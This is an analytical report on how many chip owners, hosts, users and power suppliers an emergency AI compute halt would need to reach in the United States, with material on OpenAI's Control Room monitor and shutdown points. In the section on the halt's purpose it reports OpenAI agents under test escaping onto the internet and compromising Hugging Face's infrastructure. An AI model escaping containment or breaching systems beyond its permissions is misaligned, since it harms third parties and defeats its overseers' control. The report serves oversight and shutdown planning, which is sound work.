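# How many actors an emergency compute halt must reach in China and the United States

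## What must an emergency compute halt reach, and what counts as one actor?

An emergency compute halt means stopping AI chips, within hours or days, from training or running models, either through software or by cutting network connections or power. Governments or companies might want one if an AI system slipped out of its developer's control or was being used for a large cyberattack. Many organizations own and run the chips, so the difficulty of a halt depends in part on how many of them would have to act. Counting them in the United States and China takes care because one company's chips often sit in a second company's building and do a third company's work.

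### Chips, clusters and the unit of measurement

AI compute is the capacity of chips specialized for AI, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. Developers use it for training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well, and for inference, which runs the model to answer a question or carry out a task. Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model's better attempts, also involves a good deal of inference because the model has to produce those attempts first.

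A halt can target training or inference alone. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats restricting each as a separate capacity and notes that once a dangerous system exists, governing inference is what matters. Companies already pause some training while continuing the rest. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and it kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller-scale training continued.

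AI chips differ too much in computing power for a simple count to be useful, so the usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), based on Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. 8-bit arithmetic is fast and has low precision, which is acceptable for AI work. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so one million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. This method counts idle chips the same as busy ones, which is appropriate for planning a halt because idle chips can take over work that has stopped elsewhere.

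A cluster is a group of chips networked to work on the same job. Barnett and colleagues call compute the main intervention point for a halt, and large clusters are the obvious place to start. They are also hard to hide, because their buildings draw as much power as a city. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a public database that tracks them through satellite images and building permits. At its launch in November 2025, the 13 large US data centers in the database held about 2.5 million H100e, roughly 15 percent of the computing power that chip companies had delivered worldwide. Stopping all 13 would have left about 85 percent of the world's stock untouched.

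Below, a frontier-scale site means one data center or group of adjacent buildings with at least 100,000 H100e, unless another threshold is stated. In Epoch AI's record of the largest known sites, Colossus 1 was the first to reach that size, in September 2024. It belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which SpaceX acquired.

### Where a running system can be stopped

In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) distinguishes six sites at which someone could halt a running AI agent. An agent here is a model joined to a program that carries out the model's proposed actions, such as sending an email or running code. The model and the program usually run on different firms' servers. The "deployer" in the table is whoever puts the agent to use.

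| Site | What a halt there achieves | Where it falls short | Who typically controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | No new output | Instructions already issued may still take effect | Model provider |
| Interfaces to tools and services | The agent loses a tool | The program may retry, switch tools or find another route | Deployer |
| The program's server | That copy of the program ends | Someone can start it again elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
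| The model's servers | The model answers no requests | The program keeps running, with tool calls already issued | Model provider |
| The compute hardware | No access to the processors | Export controls cover acquiring chips, not operating them | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | The equipment goes dark | Logs may suffer damage; effects elsewhere remain | Utility or data center |

Perez offers this as a sketch, since there may be other sites and the order is not a shutdown sequence. A halt at any of the six sites does not undo payments the agent has already made or changes it has already made to records.

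A compute halt acts on the servers that run a model, the processors or the electricity. Withdrawing a model, cutting off a tool or closing an agent's program leaves the chips free for other jobs. In June 2026, as Perez recounts, the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable ones. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. This took action by only one company and did not require any data center to shut down.

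Software can halt computation at the server level. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks jobs across the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works. Monitoring models watch the models under training and send Control Room the identity number of any job that must end. The next time that job requests model output, the inference engine checks its permission and refuses. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache in the permission check. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the engine refuses every request until the service is back. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs. The company's customer services use a more centralized design with separate takedown procedures.

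So a lab can stop its own research in under a minute. But the gate acts on model output, and a training run that does not need the model to generate anything would presumably have to be stopped another way, such as by ending the job on the cluster.

The processors are a less promising place for a chip maker to intervene. Researchers have proposed chips that work only while a manufacturer or regulator keeps renewing their license. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues rated such built-in mechanisms as low in technological readiness, a grade they reserve for technology without functional prototypes. They gave controls at the data center itself their highest grade, meaning no technological hurdles. For now, then, whoever controls the racks has practical control of the processors in them. Perez's scheme doesn't list that party separately. It assigns the model's servers to the model provider, which roughly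 fits Google, but many labs rent their servers from another company.

Cutting the power is often not the surest way to stop a data center. A Texas law signed in June 2025 allows data centers' electricity to be cut in a grid emergency, The Spokesman-Review reported, though legislators wrote it to prevent deadly blackouts and not with AI in mind. But some sites barely use the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that the risk-analysis firm Occam Edge tracks 12 projects with on-site generation as their primary supply, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. When the gas turbines at a small off-grid data center in Virginia failed for 24 hours in July 2026, the site kept running on diesel generators. Blacking out a site like that would require cutting off its backup supply too.

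### Four roles at one data center

Four parties may each have some influence over the same chips. The chip owner is the company or body that controls them, regardless of who owns the building or rents the capacity. The site host owns or runs the building, power and cooling for another party's chips. The user is the AI lab or other customer whose models run on the chips. The power supplier is the utility or generator operator that supplies the site's electricity.

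At the data center in Abilene, Texas, the builder, the chip owner and the chip user are separate companies. The site is the flagship of Stargate, a data center program involving OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), the infrastructure company Crusoe built the site, Oracle owns the chips, OpenAI uses them, and the power comes partly from on-site gas generation and partly from the grid. In April 2026, about 250,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) were running there. The full plan is for eight buildings with 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each, or about 1.0 million H100e in all.

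Any one of these parties may be able to stop the site. OpenAI can end its own jobs. Oracle can shut down the servers or lock its customer out. A host can switch off the electricity or cooling in the halls, but a builder does not always stay on as host, so that has to be checked site by site. A power supplier can cut its supply, though at Abilene both the gas plant and the grid would have to be cut off.

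A user can stop only its own work. Epoch AI lists both OpenAI and Microsoft as users of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, so if OpenAI alone stopped, Microsoft's jobs would keep running, and Microsoft could give the idle chips to another user. It makes sense to start the count with chip owners because an owner can stop all its customers at once.

Sometimes one company both owns and uses the chips, as Google does through its lab, Google DeepMind. In other cases, the owner and user are different companies. Anthropic uses Amazon's chips at the New Carlisle site and chips at Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceXAI, a competing developer.

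Owners come in several kinds. The hyperscalers are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five largest US owners of AI compute. Neoclouds are newer, smaller cloud companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, that mainly rent out AI chips. Converted miners are former cryptocurrency mining companies that now own AI chips or host them for others. China's state carriers are the state-owned telecom companies China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom.

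Public records do not always show who owns the chips in a data center or who uses it. Epoch AI warns in its methodology that satellite and aerial images can leave both unclear. Its ownership estimates also credit rented capacity to the cloud company and do not track who uses that capacity.

### The counting rule

An actor is an organization that can decide for itself whether to stop its part of the compute. Subsidiaries count under their parent, so Google DeepMind and Google's cloud business are one actor. Investors in a jointly owned site don't count as actors unless they control the chips.

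One reason to count companies rather than buildings is that companies can move work between buildings. When one site has to cut back, technology companies can shift workloads to data centers in other regions, according to E&E News' *How data centers can learn to turn off and help the grid*. A halt at one building may therefore leave the service running from another. A company that agrees to stop can halt work at all its buildings and refuse to move it elsewhere.

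An emergency compute halt involves two counts of actors. The first is the fewest that must agree, given that each cluster needs one party able and willing to stop it. The second is all the owners, hosts, users and power suppliers that a government or company might have to contact. Perez argues that no single party controls all the sites at which an agent must stop, and that is right for an agent with business in many places. But a compute halt only requires the chips to stop computing, and one effective stop per cluster is enough for that.

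That rule depends heavily on the word "willing". Perez recalls the Conficker worm, malicious software that began to spread in November 2008. Antivirus companies, domain registries and internet service providers worked together to contain it, and a participant later said the group could not force members to do anything because they would quit.

The smaller number has a simple formula when the parties are chip owners. Coverage is the share of a country's or the world's AI compute that a halt would stop. Rank the owners from largest to smallest and call their shares s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. For a target coverage c, the number needed is

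k(c) = the smallest k for which s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ ≥ c.

The counting rule assigns each chip to one owner, so shares do not overlap and no group of k owners can hold more than the k largest. Counting owners from largest to smallest therefore always reaches a given share with the fewest owners.

An invented country has five owners of compute. A holds 40 percent, B 25, C 15, D 12 and E 8, so the running totals are 40, 65, 80, 92 and 100. A halt meant to cover 60 percent must reach two owners. Covering 75 percent requires three, 90 percent requires four, and 95 percent requires all five. Reaching the smallest owners takes more decisions for less compute, since D and E together hold half as much as A but require two decisions instead of one.

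The number of owners a halt must reach can be sensitive to small changes in their shares. A target of exactly 80 percent needs three owners if C's share is 15 percent but four if it is 14 percent, and real shares are estimates with wide margins of error. Refusals also matter. If B refuses, the 75 percent target takes all four remaining owners, and if A refuses, it is out of reach unless a host, a user or a power supplier can stop A's chips instead.

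Suppose A, B and C are the three owners needed to reach the 75 percent target. A has its own buildings, B and C each rent space from a different host, two labs use all the chips, and each owner buys power from a different utility. A contact list of everyone involved would have ten parties (three owners, two hosts, two labs and three utilities), but the three owners could bring about the halt themselves. Two parties might be enough if both labs agreed to stop everything and the owners let no one else use the chips. The true minimum is the smallest set of parties, in any role, whose clusters add up to the target. Finding it requires knowing who uses which chips, which is much less public than who owns them.

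"A country's compute" could mean the chips its companies own or the chips within its borders. Epoch AI sorts chips by owner, and the US hyperscalers often build abroad, so an American company's share includes chips in other countries. The estimates are also based on deliveries, and a delivered chip can take weeks or months to start running.

### What the halt is for

What a halt must reach, and how many actors that involves, depends on its purpose. A halt meant to stop one company's system needs to reach only that company or, failing that, every owner whose chips run the system. A halt on all frontier training must reach every party with a cluster large enough to train a leading model, and coverage then refers only to those clusters. If a model has spread beyond its developer's control, the halt must reach any chips that could be running a copy.

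In the invented country, a lab that rents compute from A and B could stop its own system with one decision. A and B could also stop it, but both would have to act. If only A, B and C have frontier-scale sites, stopping all frontier training takes three decisions. Stopping a model that has spread might require all five owners to act and still miss copies on machines not listed in the table.

Stopping one company's system also requires knowing whose system it is, because otherwise nobody can tell which chips to switch off. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test escaped onto the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents.

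Barnett and colleagues think an AI system is relatively straightforward to shut down, technically, as long as it stays inside data centers. If the system has spread widely across personal computers, they think it is unclear whether shutdown is feasible.

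## How few companies own most of the AI compute in the United States?

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google owned the most, about 5 million H100 equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). These shares are nearly a year old because Epoch AI left out the first quarter of 2026, for which the figures were not final.

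A halt that reached those five companies could therefore stop about seven-tenths of the world's AI chips. Stopping a larger share would require reaching more companies, and a halt aimed only at the huge sites where labs train frontier models would start from a slightly different list. Epoch AI has a dataset for each kind of halt. AI Chip Owners tracks chips from the maker to the buyer, wherever the buyer installs them, while the AI data centers database mentioned earlier covers the buildings at large sites.

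### How Epoch AI works out who owns the chips

Companies rarely say how many AI chips they buy, so Epoch AI works backwards from the chip makers' sales. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data gives most of its attention to Nvidia, whose chips make up most of the world's AI compute and go to many different customers. For each large buyer, the calculation is roughly

buyer's Nvidia compute = the sum over all quarters of (buyer's share of Nvidia's data center revenue × H100e that Nvidia sold in that quarter).

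It leaves out the chips Nvidia designs for the Chinese market and adds a little for the hyperscalers because they pay lower prices than other customers.

Nvidia told investors that its five biggest customers accounted for slightly more than half of its data center revenue in the quarter ending in January 2026. Bloomberg's analysts estimated in January 2025 that Microsoft provided 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta 9.3 percent, Amazon 7.5 percent and Google 5.6 percent. The research firm Omdia estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia chips, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. Both firms rank the four companies that appear in both lists in the same order.

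The ownership estimates are weakest for 2025. Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power that year as in 2024, so 2025 purchases weigh most in the totals, but the public analyst estimates mostly date from 2024 or the first weeks of 2025. Epoch AI fills the gap by estimating shares that fit both Nvidia's own statements and the buyers' capital spending. For example, analysts had put Meta at about 11 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed flat in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have taken up a shrinking part of Meta's capital budget even as its spending kept growing fast, presumably because of AI. Epoch AI found that implausible and raised the share to about 13 percent.

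Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 are 21 percent for Microsoft, 13 percent for Meta, about 9 percent each for Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8 percent for Oracle. Epoch AI gives Amazon and Google the same figure because it lacks better evidence, but it thinks it unlikely that either was as low as 5 percent or as high as 15 percent.

Other chips are easier to assign. Epoch AI assigns all Google TPUs to Google and all Amazon Trainium chips to Amazon. It assigns most of AMD's AI chips to Meta and Microsoft, and Huawei's to Chinese buyers as a group. It estimates SpaceXAI's compute from the capacity of the company's operating data centers instead of from sales. Broadcom, Google's partner in making TPUs, plans to sell some directly to outside customers such as Anthropic, so Epoch AI says it will revisit its rule for TPUs in later quarters.

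Since nearly every input is uncertain, Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo model. The model draws a random value for each uncertain input from a plausible range, calculates how much compute each company would own, and repeats this many times. Epoch AI publishes the median of the results and a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. For Google's TPUs, the median is almost 4 million H100e and the range is 3.1 to 4.5 million.

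Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns against reading too much into overlapping ranges. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI estimates, Microsoft and Meta both own more too, and Microsoft can still be clearly ahead. An error in Nvidia's total moves several owners' holdings up or down together, so it affects their shares less than their holdings. This helps a count of actors, which depends on shares.

Google's first place also depends somewhat on the unit used to compare chips, because chips differ in memory and software as well as peak speed. Epoch AI calls the conversion to that unit approximate and says it is most accurate for training.

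### Owners needed for 50, 70 and 80 percent

Google's share is 25 percent and the five companies' combined share is 71 percent, which leaves 46 percent for Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together. These figures are nearly enough to apply the counting rule.

Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute and the second-largest owner has less, so the top two together own less than half. The top three probably own at least half. Oracle bought 7 to 8 percent of what Nvidia sold in 2025 and a smaller share before that. Google's TPUs make up about a fifth of the world's AI compute, so Nvidia's chips make up at most four-fifths, and Oracle's share of the world total should be no more than about 6 percent. That leaves at least 40 percent for Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The larger two of these three must hold at least two-thirds of that, or about 27 percent, so together with Google they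 own at least 52 percent.

If Google's TPU holdings are at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the same calculation guarantees the top three owners only about 49 percent of the world's compute, and reaching half might take a fourth. But their share is that low only if Microsoft, Meta and Amazon hold exactly equal amounts. Any inequality among them raises the top three's total, so three remains the best estimate.

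Reaching 70 percent of world compute requires all five hyperscalers. Their combined share exceeds that target by one percentage point, which is much less than the likely error. Epoch AI's newsletter, drawing on the same dataset, put their share at "about two-thirds", and at that level reaching the target would require a sixth company and perhaps a seventh.

Data on owners other than the hyperscalers are sparse. Chinese companies own just over 5 percent of world compute, which leaves about 24 percent outside both groups. At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI, then called xAI, had about 560,000 H100e at its two Colossus sites, or about 3 percent of the 20.2 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates chip makers had sold worldwide. The remaining 21 percent, about 4.2 million H100e, is in a category called "Other", which Epoch AI does not break down in full.

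The "Other" category includes neoclouds (CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale, Lambda and at least dozens more), companies that buy chips for their own use, and research bodies such as the US national laboratories. Part of the category is what Nvidia calls sovereign AI, meaning projects that governments outside the United States support. Those projects made up around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies appear to own most of them.

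CoreWeave, the biggest neocloud, probably owned more compute than xAI at the end of 2025 but less than any hyperscaler, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI puts CoreWeave's active data center capacity at 850 megawatts. In Globaia's (2026) copy of Epoch AI's site data, CoreWeave's sites have about 800 H100e per megawatt with older chips and 1,200 with newer ones. If some of the 850 megawatts goes to cooling, CoreWeave's fleet comes to between 0.5 and 1 million H100e, or 2.5 to 5 percent of the world total.

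With CoreWeave and SpaceXAI added to the five, seven owners hold 76 to 79 percent of US AI compute. One more large neocloud might bring the share to 80 percent, for eight owners in all. But if the remaining owners have only about 100,000 H100e each, or half a percent of the total, reaching 80 percent could take as many as eight more owners, for 15 in all.

| Share of world AI compute | Owners needed, end of 2025 | Who they are |
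|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 3, possibly 4 | Google and the larger two of Microsoft, Meta and Amazon |
| 70 percent | 5, possibly 6 or 7 | The five hyperscalers, then CoreWeave and SpaceXAI |
| 80 percent | 8 to about 15 | The five, CoreWeave, SpaceXAI and one to eight smaller owners |

The first row is fairly reliable. The last row is a rough estimate because it depends on how the 21 percent in "Other" divides among companies that Epoch AI does not list individually.

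### Worldwide shares and American borders

Anyone planning a halt in the United States has to convert these worldwide shares into shares of either the chips that American companies own or the chips located in the country.

Halting 80 percent of American-owned AI compute would require stopping around five to seven companies, well below the worldwide count. The five hyperscalers hold about 75 percent of the world's AI compute once China's 5 percent is excluded. Their share of American-owned compute must be at least that high, because "Other" includes some foreign companies. If every owner in "Other" were American, 80 percent of American-owned compute would be 76 percent of the world's, and stopping that much would probably take the five plus CoreWeave and SpaceXAI. If half of "Other" were foreign, it would be about 68 percent of the world's, and the five would be enough.

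Location is harder to determine because the ownership data do not record it. Globaia's copy of the site data lists American companies' sites abroad, including a Google data center at Waltham Cross, England, with about 124,000 H100e, an Oracle site in Batam, Indonesia, with 84,000, and a CoreWeave site in Norway with 51,000. Foreign companies also have compute in the United States. Core42, a subsidiary of the Emirati company G42, has about 72,000 H100e at Lake Mariner in New York State.

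Location hardly matters if Google itself decides to stop, because it can stop its chips in Oklahoma and England together. A measure that applied only inside the United States would stop Core42's chips in New York but not Google's at Waltham Cross in England.

Hyperscalers can also influence more compute than the figures show, because rented chips count under the company that provides them. Meta rents compute from Google and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents some from neoclouds and rents it out again. If a hyperscaler stopped everything it runs, the chips it rents would also sit idle, at least until their owners found other customers.

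### The count by site

A halt on frontier training can focus on the owners of very large sites rather than reach every chip, because companies usually train their biggest models on chips at one location. Epoch AI notes that joining several campuses into one cluster is still uncommon, though developers have shown it can work at smaller scales.

In late November 2026, Epoch AI's dataset covered 99 AI data centers. Together they had 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, which is the electricity their computing hardware can draw. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are close together, usually less than 10 kilometers apart, and share a chip owner or an operator. The buildings do not have to be networked together.

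Epoch AI estimates a site's compute in two steps. It first counts the cooling units and fans visible in satellite images, because the heat a site can remove limits the power its computers can use. It then works out how many chips that power could run:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the server and the network).

Sometimes a company has disclosed which chips it installed at a site, as with Colossus 1 and 2. Otherwise, Epoch AI assumes the site holds whatever chips the ownership data shows its owner was buying about one quarter earlier. The site and ownership datasets are therefore not independent, and a mistake about what Google bought would carry over into the estimates for Google's sites.

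The table below lists every chip owner with at least one operating American site above 100,000 H100e in these records. The first five rows use the late November figures, and the rest use the most recent estimate for each site. The last column shows how many other American sites the owner has above that threshold, though the true numbers may well be higher.

| Chip owner | Largest operating US site | H100e | Date of estimate | Above 500,000? | Other US sites above 100,000 |
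|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,475,000 | Late November 2026 | Yes | 1 |
| Oracle | Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1,019,000 | Late November 2026 | Yes | None found |
| Amazon | New Carlisle, Indiana | 818,000 | Late November 2026 | Yes | 2 or more |
| Meta | Prometheus, Ohio | 770,000 | Late November 2026 | Yes | 8 or more |
| Microsoft | Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 769,000 | Late November 2026 | Yes | 3 or more |
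| Google | Pryor (North), Oklahoma | 637,000 | September 2026 | Yes | 11 or more |
| Fluidstack or Anthropic | Lake Mariner, New York | 293,000 | October 2026 | No | None found |
| Undisclosed | QTS Richmond 2, Virginia | 183,000 | September 2026 | No | Unknown |
| CoreWeave | Denton, Texas | 130,000 | March 2026 | No | None found |

Six owners each have more than 500,000 H100e at a single site, and eight or nine have more than 100,000. The nine owners listed have at least 34 sites in total, so calling each company would take roughly a quarter as many calls as calling each site.

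The six largest owners are the five hyperscalers and SpaceXAI. The ownership shares date from the end of 2025, and SpaceXAI has grown a great deal since then. Its Colossus 2 site alone now has more compute than Oracle's whole fleet probably had at that time. The other owners have also grown, so SpaceXAI's current share of the world total is unclear, but a call list based on the 2025 shares would rank it too low.

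Two of the rows have uncertain owners. Lake Mariner grew from 59,000 to 293,000 H100e at the end of October, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), and its chips are Google-designed TPUs. Epoch AI's data from mid-2026 listed the neocloud Fluidstack as the owner and Anthropic as a user, but Anthropic may own the chips, since Broadcom plans to sell TPUs to it directly. QTS Richmond 2 is named after the data center company QTS, and the owner of its chips is undisclosed. That owner may already be in the table, so the count is eight or nine.

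The estimates' margins of error are wide enough to move some owners below a threshold. Epoch AI expects its compute figure for a record-setting site to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value 80 percent of the time, and it uses a factor of 1.5 for other sites. If the estimates are divided by 1.5, SpaceXAI, Oracle and Amazon remain above 500,000 H100e, Meta and Microsoft remain just above it, and Google drops to about 425,000. CoreWeave's Denton site drops to 87,000, below the 100,000 threshold, although Epoch AI expected it to reach 250,000 by the end of June.

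### Why Google was missing from the site count

Until September 2026, the two counts differed on Google, the most important owner. In Epoch AI's mid-2026 data, five companies had more than 500,000 H100e at one site: Meta (760,000), Microsoft (740,000), Amazon (690,000), SpaceXAI (560,000) and Oracle (510,000). Google owned more AI compute than any of them, but its largest site in those data, Pryor (North), had 310,000.

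The reason is that an owner's largest site depends on the size of its fleet and also on how much of the fleet is in one place:

largest site = total fleet × fraction of the fleet at that site.

SpaceXAI's fleet was about a sixth the size of Google's, but its largest site was almost twice as big as Google's largest. In mid-2026 SpaceXAI had about 840,000 H100e at its two Colossus sites, two-thirds of it at Colossus 2. Google already had about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, but only about 6 percent of it was at Pryor, its largest site.

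Google spreads its chips across mid-sized sites. Epoch AI lists 324,000 H100e in New Albany, Ohio (*Google New Albany*, 2026), 290,000 in Mesa, Arizona (*Google Mesa*, 2026), 210,000 in Bristow, Virginia (*Google Bristow*, 2026), and 108,000 in Red Oak, Texas (*Google Red Oak*, 2026). With Pryor and seven more in Ohio, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon and Virginia, Google has at least twelve American sites above 100,000 H100e. Those twelve hold about 2.6 million H100e, roughly half of what Google owned worldwide at the end of 2025. The rest is presumably in smaller, older or foreign data centers and in sites that Epoch AI has not found.

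Google has since joined the list. Epoch AI's *Google Pryor (North)* (2026) lists the site at 637,000 H100e in September. It was the fifth-largest site in the dataset in early November, until an increase at Meta's Prometheus moved it down the ranking. Drone images from 8 September showed cooling fans turning at Pryor's second building, and Epoch AI used them to confirm that the building was running.

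That estimate calls for caution, though, because it has changed substantially. The mid-2026 data had 310,000 H100e at Pryor in May. At the end of July, an earlier version of Epoch AI's *Google Pryor (North)* (2026) had only 26,000 running and projected 763,000 by the end of September. The next figure was 637,000 for the same 368 megawatts of IT power, so the reduction must come from what Epoch AI assumed about the chips.

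The figures for Meta's largest site, Prometheus, changed similarly. The mid-2026 data put it at 760,000 H100e in May, Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) gave only 536,000 at the start of October, and the late November figure is 770,000. Prometheus is also hard to count by site because it combines tents, ordinary data center buildings and space in facilities that other companies run. Whether it counts as one site or several depends on Epoch AI's grouping rule, but Meta owns the chips in all of it.

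In June 2026, someone planning a halt who contacted every company with more than 500,000 H100e at one site would have reached five companies but missed Google, which owned a quarter of the world's AI compute. That omission could have mattered even if the halt covered only training, because Google had several sites above 200,000 H100e, and a developer that can join campuses into one cluster doesn't need a single giant site. A giant site may also be split among many users and jobs, in which case its size is weak evidence that anyone is training a frontier model there.

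What companies are asked to shut down matters as much as which companies are asked. The five largest sites in late November belonged to SpaceXAI, Oracle, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. They accounted for 4.4 of the dataset's 15.7 gigawatts, or 28 percent, and Epoch AI estimates that the dataset covers 46 percent of the world's deployed AI compute. If power is used as a stand-in for compute, shutting down those five sites would stop about 13 percent of the world total. Stopping all of the five companies' chips would involve the same number of decision-makers but would stop about 49 percent, based on shares at the end of 2025.

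### How much the site data miss

The estimate that the dataset covers 46 percent of the world's AI compute is for 3 December 2026, and its 90 percent confidence interval is 30 to 79 percent. Coverage has risen quickly from about 26 percent at the end of March 2026, when known sites held 5.2 million H100e, compared with the 20.2 million sold by the end of 2025. More than half of the world's AI compute is probably still at sites the dataset does not include.

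Some of the gaps come from Epoch AI's choices about what to include. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives the usual threshold as about 100 megawatts of IT power once a site is complete, with a lower threshold outside the United States. The dataset also concentrates on data centers that began operating in 2024 or later, so it can miss older buildings refitted with AI chips. This probably matters most for companies that had large cloud businesses before the AI boom, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

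Other gaps come from the method. Smaller sites attract less news coverage and are harder to find. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips but show no obvious cooling fans from above.

These gaps affect the two site counts differently. Epoch AI has prioritized the largest sites and thinks it has probably found most of the record-holding ones, though it may have missed one or more. Even with chips as efficient as those at Pryor, a site with 500,000 H100e needs nearly 300 megawatts and is hard to overlook, so the count of six owners above that level is unlikely to be far off. The count of eight or nine owners above 100,000 H100e is less reliable, and newer chips are making it worse because they need less power. A site using H100 chips needed about 145 megawatts to reach 100,000 H100e, while Google's Red Oak site exceeds that level with 77 megawatts. An owner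 with a single modern site could now have more than 100,000 H100e and still fall below Epoch AI's power threshold for tracking.

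## How many actors do neoclouds and converted crypto miners add?

Neoclouds and converted miners would add about a dozen companies to an American call list, but only one of them, CoreWeave, is clearly a large chip owner, with perhaps 5 percent of the world's AI compute. Most converted miners mainly host chips already counted under another company, so adding them makes the list longer without covering more compute. They could still serve as a backup in an emergency, because a company that runs a building may be able to cut its power when the chip owner refuses or doesn't answer.

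### From mining coins to hosting chips

Neoclouds often borrow the money to buy the chips they rent out, and many lease the buildings where the chips run. Some of those buildings belong to former crypto miners.

A cryptocurrency miner runs specialized machines around the clock to earn newly issued coins. The machines are useless for AI, but the miner also has land, a substation and a large grid connection, which a newcomer can wait years to get. To host AI, the miner removes the machines or clears a plot, builds halls with heavier cooling and backup power, and leases them to a company that brings its own chips, an arrangement called colocation. The neoclouds CoreWeave and Crusoe both began as crypto miners, so the two groups overlap.

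Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner based in Austin, Texas, was early to move into hosting. In June 2024 it announced 12-year contracts to host CoreWeave's computers, using about 200 megawatts (MW), while it continued mining. One of the sites, in Dalton, Georgia, was due to be running in the first half of 2025. According to Globaia's copy of the site data, satellite images from August 2025 showed a building without cooling units. The data list the site as running from February 2026.

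Hosting also takes much less money than owning chips. The former miner TeraWulf's building costs are about $8.9 million per megawatt of critical IT load, the power available to the computers themselves (Griffin, 2026, *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*). Dalton's full cost in the site data, chips included, is $1.06 billion for 28 MW, or about $38 million per megawatt. If the two sites are comparable, computing equipment accounts for about three-quarters of the cost, which a miner that only hosts leaves to its tenant. IREN instead bought chips for its own buildings, so it is both owner and host.

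### Running capacity and promised capacity

These companies often announce contracted capacity, which is usually much larger than what is running. CoreWeave had over 1.7 gigawatts (GW) of active power at its latest quarterly report and over 4.6 GW under contract, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Only the active power matters to a halt today, but the contracts can help a planner identify whom they may need to call later.

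Core Scientific was billing customers for 485 MW on September 30, 2026, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026). Its contracts total about 1,120 MW. StatementDog's transcript of its August earnings call, *Core Scientific Inc (CORZ) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), lists 590 MW for CoreWeave and 530 MW in a new deal with the chip maker AMD.

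Some of the other miners have barely started. Cipher recorded its first revenue from an AI lease in the third quarter of 2026, according to NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026). Hut 8 (2026) said its contracted projects were still advancing toward delivery.

In the table, a dash marks a figure missing from this count.

| Company | Owns AI chips or hosts them? | Running | Contracted or expected |
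|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Owns | Over 1,700 MW worldwide | Over 4,600 MW, including what is running |
| Nebius | Owns | About 57,000 H100e at Vineland, New Jersey; total — | — |
| Lambda | Owns | — | — |
| Crusoe | Owns some, and builds sites for others | — | — |
| Fluidstack | Listed as owner at Lake Mariner, though Anthropic may own the chips | Most of Lake Mariner's 293,000 H100e | More at Lake Mariner and at sites in Texas |
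| Core Scientific | Hosts | 485 MW | About 1,120 MW, including what is running |
| TeraWulf | Hosts | 102 MW earning rent in the third quarter | 336 MW more at Lake Mariner by the end of March 2027 |
| Galaxy | Hosts CoreWeave at Helios, Texas | — | 160,000 H100e, projected for mid-2026 |
| IREN | Owns, in its own buildings | — | — |
| Cipher | Hosts | First lease revenue in the third quarter | — |
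| Applied Digital | Mainly hosts, including for CoreWeave | — | — |
| Hut 8 | Mainly hosts | — | Projects under way |

Six of the twelve own chips, if Fluidstack counts as an owner, and the other six are mainly hosts. The table leaves out dozens of smaller neoclouds.

Adding up the megawatts in the table would count some chips twice. Core Scientific has nearly finished delivering its first contract, with CoreWeave, and is still building for its second. So nearly all of its 485 MW must power CoreWeave's chips, and CoreWeave presumably includes that power in its own 1.7 GW.

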